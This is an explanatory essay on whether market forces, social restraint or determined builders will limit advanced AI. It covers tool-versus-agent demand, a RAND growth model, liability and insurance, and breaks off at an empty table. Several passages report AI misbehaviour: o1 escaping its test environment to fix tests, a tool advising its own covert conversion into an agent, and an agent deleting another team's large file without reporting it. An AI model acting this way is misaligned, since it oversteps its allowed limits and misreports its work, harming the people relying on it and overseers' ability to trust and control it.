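# Will market forces or social restraint limit the development of advanced AI?

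## The question and the three answers to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a text or writing a program. Companies and governments are building systems that do more and more of this work and increasingly act on their own. How far this development will go depends partly on engineering, but also on what customers will pay for, what societies will permit, and what a determined builder can do against everyone else's wishes.

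There are three competing claims about whether market forces or social restraint will limit the development of advanced AI. The market claim is that companies build what sells, and buyers want useful machines that stay under their control, so no one will buy machines that think and act for themselves. The restraint claim is that societies will stop or slow the development of such machines because people find them dangerous or wrong, or fear for their jobs. The determined-actor claim is that a few rich and committed companies, states or individuals will build them regardless.

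All three answers appeared in one exchange in 2011. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the science fiction writer Charles Stross argued against the idea that machines will soon begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Stross made the market claim by writing that people who want useful work from a machine will leave out the awkward parts of a human mind, such as laziness and "motivations of its own". Stross then made the restraint claim, suggesting that societies might restrict research on borderline autonomous intelligences, much as they restrict destructive research on human embryos. A reader who signed as Simon gave the third answer in the comments. Simon claimed to be able to name half a dozen people, Simon included, who would build such a machine tomorrow "and damn the consequences".

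### From route advice to a car that drives itself

Tool AI answers, predicts or advises, and leaves each decision and action to a person. A phone app that recommends a driving route is an example, because the driver can ignore it. But the novelist William Hertling (2014) remarked in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* that Google Maps has an "opinion" about the right way to go, which often differed from his own and was usually correct.

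A passenger in a self-driving car names a destination, and the car steers, brakes and changes its route when traffic builds up. Such a car is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts with little or no approval for each one. Hertling expected owners to want a self-driving car to look for faster routes, perhaps go around a dangerous neighbourhood, and do what it must to avoid an accident, all without asking.

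Autonomy is how much a system does between one human decision and the next. A self-driving car, which completes a whole trip, has more autonomy than a route app, which suggests a route and waits. Software that ran a fleet of such cars for a day, choosing which passengers to collect and when to recharge, would have more autonomy than either.

An AI can be autonomous in this sense without having consciousness or a will of its own, but the older arguments often treat these as the same thing. Stross did not want a car that argued about where to go. Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, asked who would buy one that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise. Probably very few people would, but a car can cross a continent unaided and still go only where its owner sends it. Naam also expected plenty of demand for an AI secretary that carried out complex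 instructions and dealt with other people on its owner's behalf, which would make it an agent. Even a widespread dislike of wilful machines therefore doesn't settle how much autonomy buyers want.

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Restraint means holding back a technology that an actor could pursue and has reason to want. It may be a delay, a limit on some uses or a lasting refusal. A company that drops a product because nobody will buy it is not showing restraint, because it no longer has a reason to want the product.

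### How all three claims can be partly true

The three claims contradict one another if each is taken as absolute. If nobody wanted autonomous machines, societies would have nothing to restrain and no determined builder would exist. Weaker versions of the claims can all be true at once. Hospitals might buy only advisory systems while a parliament bans autonomous ones from certain jobs and a military laboratory builds one in secret. The market claim would then be correct about the hospitals, the restraint claim about the parliament, and the determined-actor claim about the laboratory. The remaining dispute is over whether the market, restraint or determined actors settle the outcome.

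The determined-actor claim is easier to support because it requires only one exception, whereas lack of demand or social restraint can keep a technology from existing only by stopping practically everyone able to build it. But if building the most capable systems costs more than anyone can raise without paying customers, those customers' preferences constrain even a determined builder.

### Speed, direction, ceiling and use

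"Limiting AI" can mean four things. A force might limit the speed of development, meaning how fast capabilities improve. It might limit the direction, meaning which kinds of system developers choose to build. It might set a ceiling on how capable systems ever become. Or it might limit only the use of systems that already exist.

With cars, a two-year halt to road tests limits the speed of development. A rule that every car must have an attentive human driver changes its direction, because it pushes manufacturers towards driver assistance and away from driverless cars. A city that keeps driverless taxis out of its centre limits use, but the taxis still operate elsewhere. A ceiling would mean that no one anywhere ever builds a car that needs no driver. That is a far stronger condition than the others, and almost no evidence about a single city or decade could establish it.

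Slowing AI development is especially easy to confuse with putting a ceiling on it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that superintelligence will arrive "before too long" unless something prevents it, and took that phrase to mean roughly within centuries. A twenty-year pause would be an enormous political achievement, but it would not change that conclusion. It would matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what will happen by 2035.

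The direction of AI development is also a separate question from its speed. The economist Robin Hanson made this point against Stross in *Stross on Singularity*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Stross had predicted machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Hanson replied that most thoughtful believers in the singularity would probably agree that designers will make AI attentive to people's wishes where they can, but that we can infer little from this about when AI will appear or how fast it will improve. A very obedient machine might still be very capable and arrive soon.

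A hospital that refuses to let software prescribe drugs limits one use of AI, but the developer can still sell the same model to a bank and train a better one next year. One kind of limit can lead to another. Lost sales may leave less money for the next model, and a long delay may give opponents time to organise. But each of these effects needs its own evidence.

### Butler, Turing and Chalmers

The argument is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name "Cellarius". He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. In doing so, people give machines ever more power to regulate themselves and act on their own, and so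 create their own successors. Butler shared the market claim's premise that people build machines for their own benefit, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that this benefit would carry development past the point of human control. He ended the letter, which is playful in tone, by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately, and argued that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

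Butler reworked the letter into part of a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator crosses a mountain range and discovers a country that gave up its advanced machinery centuries earlier. A professor's treatise had persuaded the inhabitants that machines would supplant them. The professor answers the obvious objection that machines must remain servants because they exist only to meet human wants. Machines "serve that they may rule", the professor replies, because anyone who neglects them or uses inferior ones falls behind competitors, so everyone has a reason to keep improving them. The professor reports that some people are content with this prospect and argue that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings them better food and clothing more cheaply. The professor rejects this view with horror, and expects the horror to be so widespread that the country will immediately stop mechanical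 progress. One opponent argues that a machine is merely an extra limb and a spade only a longer forearm, which is close to what people now mean when they call AI a tool.

The opponent loses, and the Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years and forbid new ones. They choose that cutoff after years of arguing about whether to spare a type of laundry press, called a mangle, that was popular with washerwomen. A civil war follows and is said to have halved the population. In the war, the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weaponry, on the advice of their own professors, and several new weapons are developed.

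A satirical novel is no evidence about how real societies behave, but Butler understood what restraint involves. Somebody has to decide what to forbid, the cutoff will be partly arbitrary, and people who oppose a technology in general may badly want it while they are fighting. Butler also made restraint easier for Erewhon than it would be for most countries, because mountains cut it off from the world and it had no foreign rival to fear after giving up its machines.

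In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He said that building them would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced a good deal since Galileo's day, and that intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs would also object. Turing thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken about their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand the machines and keep up with them. He also thought that machines would probably overtake people soon after they began to think. His forecast of opposition concerns motives and leaves open whether the opponents could stop development.

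Chalmers took up that matter more systematically in 2010. He began with an argument published in 1965 by the statistician I. J. Good. A machine better than humans at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still, and so on. This process is now called recursive self-improvement when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Chalmers split the argument into steps: there will be AI of human level, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that superintelligence, which he put at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that keeps humans or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

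The condition distinguishes between what people cannot do and what they will not do. Progress might stall for technical reasons. If a 10% gain in intelligence led only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about a fifth above where it started. Machines might also improve at programming without improving much at anything else that matters. Chalmers took both possibilities seriously but thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. He named two: disinclination, in which those who could build the machines do not want to, and active prevention, in which others stop those who do by legal, financial or military means. The market claim is a theory of disinclination. The restraint claim also relies on active prevention, which is harder because it has to keep working for as long as anybody still wants to build the machines.

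Chalmers doubted that restraint could work indefinitely. Cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, agreed in a discussion with him that their government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because prevention would only make it likelier that a foreign power built it first. This was one group's opinion in one discussion, not a test of what a government would do, but the argument has persisted. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, used it against Chalmers's motivational defeaters, arguing that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, which would draw states into an arms race.

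Chalmers also considered a compromise, in which developers build AI that answers questions or carries out set tasks but has no goals of its own. He saw a case for building such systems first, but he did not expect the arrangement to last, because someone would eventually create AI with humanlike capacities, if only by copying a human brain in software. He also warned that where financial, intellectual or military competition drives development, it may push developers to ignore any constraint that slows them down. Even so, he did not think superintelligence was certain. He thought it far from obvious that there would be defeaters, but he did not rule them out.

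In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At the leading frontier developers, AI writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research that goes into the next models, so part of the loop that Good described is already running, though people are still involved. So the strictest version of the market claim, that companies would only ever build tools, was wrong. It is still unclear how much autonomy buyers will pay for, and in which kinds of work.

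## Do buyers pay for tools or for agents?

Companies already sell AI agents, so the remaining market claim is the narrower one that buyers want systems that do a particular job, and that a general machine acting on its own adds little anyone would pay for. The engineer Eric Drexler made a long, detailed case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

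### Bounded services in place of one general agent

Drexler argues that people value an AI system for the service it performs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every skill. Customers as a group do need a steady supply of new services, but Drexler counts developing an AI service as a service too, one that AI research tools can increasingly perform under human direction. With that included, a collection of separate systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, could eventually do everything people expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do any intellectual work that a person can. None of these separate systems has to rewrite itself or pursue open-ended goals in the world, so he concluded that AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

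Engineering design is one of Drexler's worked examples. A client describes a product, one component turns the conversation into a rough concept, and a second turns the concept into a technical specification. Other components propose, simulate and score designs, and the client looks at the results and revises the request. Drexler argued that the client's involvement doesn't hold this work back, because finding out what the client wants is part of designing the product. He also expected optimisation to keep each component from thinking about anything outside its task, including world domination, because that would waste computing time.

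Pressure to get results is a good reason to expect that an AI won't pursue unrelated interests, but a weaker reason to expect that it won't cut corners. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The pressure to get a result had kept the model on task, but not within the boundaries its developers had in mind.

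Drexler was also defending something broader than tool AI. In a talk at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, he said that agents "are not central, they are products". His AI services include self-driving cars, which are plainly agents. He doubted the value of a single agent with unlimited scope. A buyer could accept his whole argument and still pay for software that works all night without consulting anyone, provided its task has limits.

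Drexler expected people to give up control in missile defence and financial trading, where a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that lets AI act directly. He argued that strategic decisions are different because they allow time for thought and their criteria are often disputed. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy provides for an immediate response. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly if necessary. Drexler therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority and lose little by doing so.

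Most paid work is neither missile defence nor grand strategy. At a company that handles thousands of refund requests a day, no senior executive wants to consider the options for each one. Drexler's distinction is about who will keep control at the top of an organisation, and agents could still do much of the work at lower levels.

He expected weak commercial demand to delay general agents, but he thought that somebody would probably still build them unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to realise "the dream of AGI". He also thought that comprehensive services would make them easier to build. His argument starts from market demand but reaches the determined-actor claim, because he expected people to build general agents for reasons other than profit.

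### Tools and colleagues

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, put the preference for tools more bluntly: "We need intelligent tools." He argued that the world already has more than enough conscious agents, so nobody needs artificial ones. His other objection concerned responsibility, since a machine that can be copied is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Dennett once asked students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf, and not as a stand-in for its owner. Locking up a robot that broke the contract would barely inconvenience it, and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software.

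Buyers therefore can't share the blame with an AI, but they may still buy agents. A business that hires a driverless taxi needs a company to take responsibility for the journey, and the taxi's operator can sign the contract. Dennett's robot has to deserve legal standing of its own, which is much more than customers normally ask of a machine.

Dennett was mainly saying what people should build, and his view of what they were likely to buy was much less comforting. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he warned that people were handing control of their lives to artificial agents that cannot think. Each step "makes good local sense, is an offer you can't refuse", because a calculator is better than pencil and paper and a satellite navigator saves reading a map. In a 2019 debate with Chalmers, which the editor John Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence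 Impossible?*, Dennett's slogan was that people want "intelligent tools, not artificial colleagues". Although he disliked the prospect, he also predicted that the major market for AI would be care of the elderly, where sellers would have good commercial reasons to make machines seem human.

Chalmers replied with the example of Tesla's cars, which were already on sale. The cars used to display a route and leave the driver to follow it. Then Tesla added a "navigate on autopilot" button that let the car follow the route itself, including changing motorways, although at that time it could not drive on ordinary city streets. Chalmers expected the same incentives to remove people from financial, military and scientific work. Dennett asked in reply how much autonomy anyone wants, and said that he took autonomy to mean free will. Tesla's customers were getting something more modest, a car that drove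 for longer between human decisions.

### What it costs to keep a person in the loop

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen made a general argument from this pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Buyers want a result, and they settle for advice while the machine can't deliver the result. An investor doesn't want a stock tip that is good for a few microseconds, and a traveller doesn't want directions for their own sake because, as Gwern put it, "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving".

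Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took. If human approval takes a share *h* of the total time, no improvement to the machine can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, so improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions.

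By the same rule, approval takes up a larger share of the total time as AI improves. Suppose software takes 50 minutes to prepare a piece of work and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Dropping the approval saves a sixth of the time. If the software becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 minutes, and dropping the approval saves two thirds of the time. Owners therefore have a stronger reason to turn a tool into an agent as the tool improves.

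People may also make the result worse. In advanced chess, each player is a person working with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters contributed a great deal by choosing among the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing opening moves.

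Chess suits this argument unusually well because the rules are fixed and everybody agrees who has won. A doctor who checks a recommendation may also notice that somebody asked the wrong question, which a chess player never has to do. Gwern's trading example is less clear-cut. Firms that compete on speed keep few people in the loop, so when something goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital, staff may not find the fault before losses mount. These losses are a cost of autonomy that a calculation based only on time leaves out.

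Even where the rules require a person to oversee a system, that person may do little. Gwern reported that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that there were signs the workload was leading those pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny. A system whose user approves everything without reading it is effectively an agent, but a survey of companies on whether a human approves their AI's decisions will count it as a tool.

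Gwern conceded that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought that "the pressure will always be there". He and Drexler agree about trading and fast military decisions, but differ over how much other work resembles those cases. The essay's reading list describes Drexler simply as arguing that narrow tool AI will win economically.

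### Does acting make a system more capable?

On the argument so far, a tool might be as intelligent as an agent and only slower to use. Gwern argued that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can learn and compute more efficiently. Many of Gwern's examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards it receives.

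One advantage comes from choosing what to learn from. Suppose a system must find a hidden boundary on a line by asking which side of it various points lie on. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of 1/*ε* answers to get the error down to *ε*. If it can use each answer to choose the next point, it can keep halving the remaining interval, and the number of answers it needs grows only with log(1/*ε*). For an error of 1%, that means about seven questions instead of about a hundred. Real problems are rarely this simple, but the same principle applies.

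Another advantage of agents is that they can reach situations nobody has recorded. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, because a grip requires a long sequence of precise movements. A robot that can test its best attempt, learn from it and try again will find a successful grip much sooner. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which led it to positions that did not occur in the human games. Gwern found smaller benefits of the same kind throughout machine learning, in networks that choose which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a hard problem.

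Gwern's evidence shows that developers have good reason to let systems act while they learn, but it gives much less reason to think that customers must let them act without approval afterwards. A network that chooses which corner of a photograph to examine does nothing its owner would want to approve. AlphaGo acted on a simulated board, and its owners could have used the finished program just to advise human players. Drexler separated the development of an AI system from the product because a system can learn by acting in training and then perform a strictly limited service.

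Training a system by letting it act makes tools less stable as a commercial category, because the developer already has much of what it needs to sell an agent. Whether the product suggests an action or completes the task is then partly a packaging decision, which the developer can change whenever customers ask.

Gwern also offered a "trivial" proof. An agent can always choose to only communicate, and then it is a tool. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible, but buyers care about what they can rely on. A company that buys software to recommend purchases may be paying partly for the certainty that it won't place an order, and an agent that has learned to hold back most of the time doesn't provide that certainty.

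### Advice to remove the adviser's limits

Stuart Armstrong's post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with its owner's resources, those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer and faster than anything else the owner has. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan will therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". The plan might have the same effect less openly, through a complicated series of steps or by arranging for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice.

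One reader of the post objected that a tool does nothing by default, so an instruction to do a finite task and stop would rule out a permanent agent, which doesn't stop. Another replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still involve turning the tool into an agent. Others doubted that the two categories were clear enough to support any conclusion. A calculator is a tool and a cat is an agent, but readers disagreed about a trading program and wondered about a robot vacuum cleaner. A further reply conceded that the argument works in a toy case and called extending it to the real world "a much longer project".

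The argument works as a claim about what software will secretly plan only if the software's search is broad enough to include changes to itself, and a route planner's isn't. It is more convincing as a claim about honest business advice. If a company asks software for the cheapest way to run its warehouse, the software might reasonably recommend letting it place the orders, and the owner may well agree. One commenter asked how anyone would stop people from giving a tool more freedom in small steps that each look sensible at the time. This is very close to Dennett's unrefusable offer, and it can happen even if the software isn't seeking more freedom.

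### RAND's estimate of what agents could be worth

The economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) estimated how much money is at stake if societies stop at tools. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, compares two extreme economies. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents are at least as productive as an average worker and can replace people in any job. Firms can create more agents by buying more compute.

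The two economies start with the same capital, population and technology in 2025. They produce goods and services according to these equations:

- Tool World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)
- Agent World: *Y* = *K*^α × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. *N* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is how many human workers each agent is worth. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma set at 0.35. In Tool World, labour can grow only as fast as the population, which grows by 0.5% to 0.7% a year in the model. In Agent World, *N* grows with the stock of compute, and the price of compute falls by 15% a year until it reaches a floor.

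Research works in a similar way. Technology improves with the number of researchers, but each discovery makes the next one harder. AI tools make a human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive. Agents join the research workforce, and their numbers can grow faster than the difficulty. From some year between 2026 and 2030, cheaper compute can also increase the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports. This represents AI helping to make more AI.

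Nobody knows the values of most of these quantities, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model 1,000 times up to 2045 with a different random combination of values each time. An agent might be worth 1 to 10 human workers in production and 1 to 20 in research. Society might spend from 0.3% to 10% of gross domestic product (GDP) on computing hardware. The number of agents per unit of compute varied by a factor of a thousand, and it had a larger effect than any other quantity on the difference in growth.

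| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average. Sytsma variously describes its economy as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large by 2045. A steady 3.8-point gap would make it only about 2.1 times as large, since growth of 5.8% instead of 2.0% for 20 years gives (1.058/1.020)^20.

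The rest comes from averaging. Growth compounds, so a few explosive runs raise the average size of the economy far more than they raise the average growth rate. If there were only two runs, one with no gap in growth and the other with a gap of 7.6 points, the average gap would be 3.8 points. After 20 years, the agent economy would be the same size as the tool economy in the first run and about 4.2 times as large in the second, for an average of 2.6 times. Sytsma's 1,000 runs include some in which Agent World's GDP is several orders of magnitude larger. The median gap was 2.6 points, which would make the agent economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. That is still an enormous gain, and it describes a typical run better than "three times" does.

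Most importantly, the model assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what people intend. Its agents cause no accidents and need no shutdowns. This makes the cost of checking an agent's work zero, but that cost is what Drexler, Dennett and Gwern are really arguing about. The model also assumes that workers move smoothly to new roles and that there is no political backlash. Sytsma says the result is an upper bound, not a forecast, and that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising because the model defines Tool World as limited by the size of the human population.

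Much of the rest of the result depends on the assumption that agents can replace people perfectly. If agents and people need each other, a shortage of people would hold back Agent World too, and growth would probably be far lower. Even within the model, agents added little to growth where they made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, while the growth gap reached at least 25 percentage points a year by 2045 where they made up 90% or more. A company deciding whether to buy its first agents would therefore see almost none of that gain.

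No single customer can buy all the benefits of Agent World either. In the median run, allowing agents to begin multiplying a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP, but that value is spread across the whole economy. A customer pays only for the part that reaches its own accounts, after the costs of supervision and mistakes. The model gives governments a reason to want agents and investors a reason to hope, but it can't be used to estimate what a hospital or an insurer would pay for one.

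### Where useful and autonomous are still alternatives

Buyers' behaviour so far fits Gwern's account of where AI is heading better than Stross's idea that people will be content with AI that has no motivation of its own. Drivers accepted route advice and then cars that follow the route. Trading firms gave their algorithms control because slower rivals lose money. Now that agents can finish a day's programming work, a customer who had to approve every step would lose much of the benefit. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development to stop, say that companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. That is a telling concession from opponents of the product, although it doesn't measure demand.

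Some evidence also supports the tool side. Sytsma cites research published in 2025 suggesting that AI has so far complemented human workers more than it has replaced them, as one would expect in Tool World, and notes that adoption varies widely between businesses and activities. But that research covers systems older than the agents on sale at the end of 2026, so it shows how companies used AI when mostly assistants were available.

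None of these writers measured how customers divide their spending between tools and agents, and the obvious measures can mislead. Counting messages overstates demand for tools, because a person who wants advice may send fifty in a day while a person who delegates a day's programming sends one. The longest time an agent runs unattended reflects the software's ability more than ordinary customers' demand. Revenue from products sold as agents excludes agents that companies build for themselves on top of a general model, and it includes products whose users still approve every action.

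Autonomy is now a large part of what makes a machine useful for much work, especially long jobs whose results are easy to check and whose mistakes are easy to undo, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. But when the result is hard to judge or the harm is permanent, as with a decision to operate on a patient, a buyer may sensibly pay more for advice than for action. Demand therefore steers AI development towards agents with limited jobs and an owner who can stop them, but it is unlikely to limit how capable AI becomes. The skills that make a limited agent worth buying, such as planning, using software and recovering from mistakes, are also skills that a general agent would need, so customers who would never buy a general agent may still pay for most of its development.

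## Errors, liability and insurance as brakes on autonomy

An agent that can finish a job may still be a bad purchase if its mistakes cost more than its work is worth. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases much of its forecast on this point. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies only as fast as people learned to use them. They expect AI's effects to take decades and people to stay in control, mostly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

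### Why capable systems may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them. A developer may improve a model in months, but a bank then has to find out where it fails, retrain staff and rearrange the work around it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

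Another obstacle is the "capability-reliability gap": a system can often do a task in a demonstration long before anyone can safely leave it alone with the task. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because every round put people at risk. Companies also rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an agent may have to learn separately at each one.

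None of this depends on AI progress stalling. Some readers came round to Narayanan and Kapoor's view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two wrote that these readers may have misunderstood their view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has an effect. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials.

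*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but objects that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection, because an agent that writes software can do some of the work of fitting itself into a company, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Slow adoption so far is therefore weak evidence about how quickly companies will adopt much better agents.

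### When a firm will risk a mistake

Suppose an agent saves a firm *v* on each task and makes a mistake with probability *p*. A mistake causes a loss *L*, of which the firm bears a share *k* and other people bear the rest. A firm that cares only about its average profit adopts the agent if

*v* > *p* × *k* × *L*

Suppose the saving is $20, the chance of a mistake is 1% and the loss is $10,000. The table shows what the firm does under different conditions.

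| Condition | Saving per task | Firm's expected loss per task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears the whole loss | $20 | $100 | Declines |
| Firm bears a tenth of the loss | $20 | $10 | Adopts |
| Firm bears the whole loss, but mistakes fall to 0.1% | $20 | $10 | Adopts |
| Firm bears the whole loss and pays $5 for a check that catches nine in ten mistakes | $15 | $10 | Adopts |

In the second case, the agent does $100 of expected damage to save $20, and the firm still profits because $90 of the damage falls on somebody else. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction and so is not reflected in the price. Market forces discourage only the harms that firms pay for.

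Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. American garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, because their workers and customers bore much of the resulting harm. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. Social media companies have mostly escaped such pressure, partly because harm is much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than to a faulty vehicle. The share *k* therefore depends on the law and on whether victims can tell what hurt them, afford to sue and prove their case.

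The last two rows of the table show why this brake tends to loosen. Even a fully liable firm will find agents worth adopting once they make fewer mistakes or are cheap to check. Narayanan and Kapoor share Gwern's doubts about having a person approve every action. They favour audits, automatic monitoring, narrow access to data and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. These measures let the agent act on its own most of the time, so even market discipline as they describe it leads to supervised agents more than to tools.

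### What courts and insurers charge for

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada bore the whole loss, but the damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars, and few passengers will go to a tribunal over such a sum.

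A much larger award followed in August 2025, over a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had killed a young woman while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. A federal jury in Miami put the victims' losses at $129 million, found Tesla responsible for a third of that, or about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's total bill of about $243 million was nearly twice the whole loss, so in effect *k* was almost 2. Tesla had to pay even though the driver was responsible for watching the road. Keeping a person formally in charge may therefore protect manufacturers less than they expect.

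Insurance complicates the adoption rule because it replaces an uncertain loss with a premium. If the premium is the same however a firm uses AI, the firm has less reason to be careful. Ordinary liability policies often worked this way because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion of almost any use of AI. A firm whose policy contains such a clause must bear the excluded losses itself or buy separate cover.

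Some companies now sell that cover. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance for agents with testing against its own safety standard. If such tests predict mistakes well, insurers can charge firms with safer agents less. But thousands of firms may rely on the same model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them at once, which is hard for an insurer to cover. The exclusions are optional and the specialist policies are new, so they suggest that insurers are worried but are weaker evidence that the average firm now pays for most of the harm its AI does.

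### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. Several families sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed one case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

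Lawsuits probably made Character.AI harder to rescue, but it might have failed without them. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In its court filing, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes, it cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" and described AI entertainment as costly to develop.

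According to *An Update on Character.ai*, the platform was still running when the company filed for bankruptcy. The company hoped a buyer would keep it going and planned to wind it down otherwise. Pressure from courts and regulators seems to have led the company to stop minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, about a year before the bankruptcy.

Bankruptcy also limits *k*. A company with $50 million that does $1 billion of harm can pay at most 5% of it, whatever a court orders, and its owners normally can't lose more than they invested. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a more extreme version of this problem, in which a very powerful company causes a catastrophe before its poor attitude to safety puts it out of business.

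These chatbots were also not especially autonomous. According to the families, the chatbots hurt people through conversation. Liability for that kind of harm gives companies a reason to keep teenagers away from AI companions, but no particular reason to avoid building agents that write software on their own overnight.

### Do buyers reward agents that cheat less?

An agent cheats when it appears to complete a task by exploiting a loophole or crossing a boundary, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using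 and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
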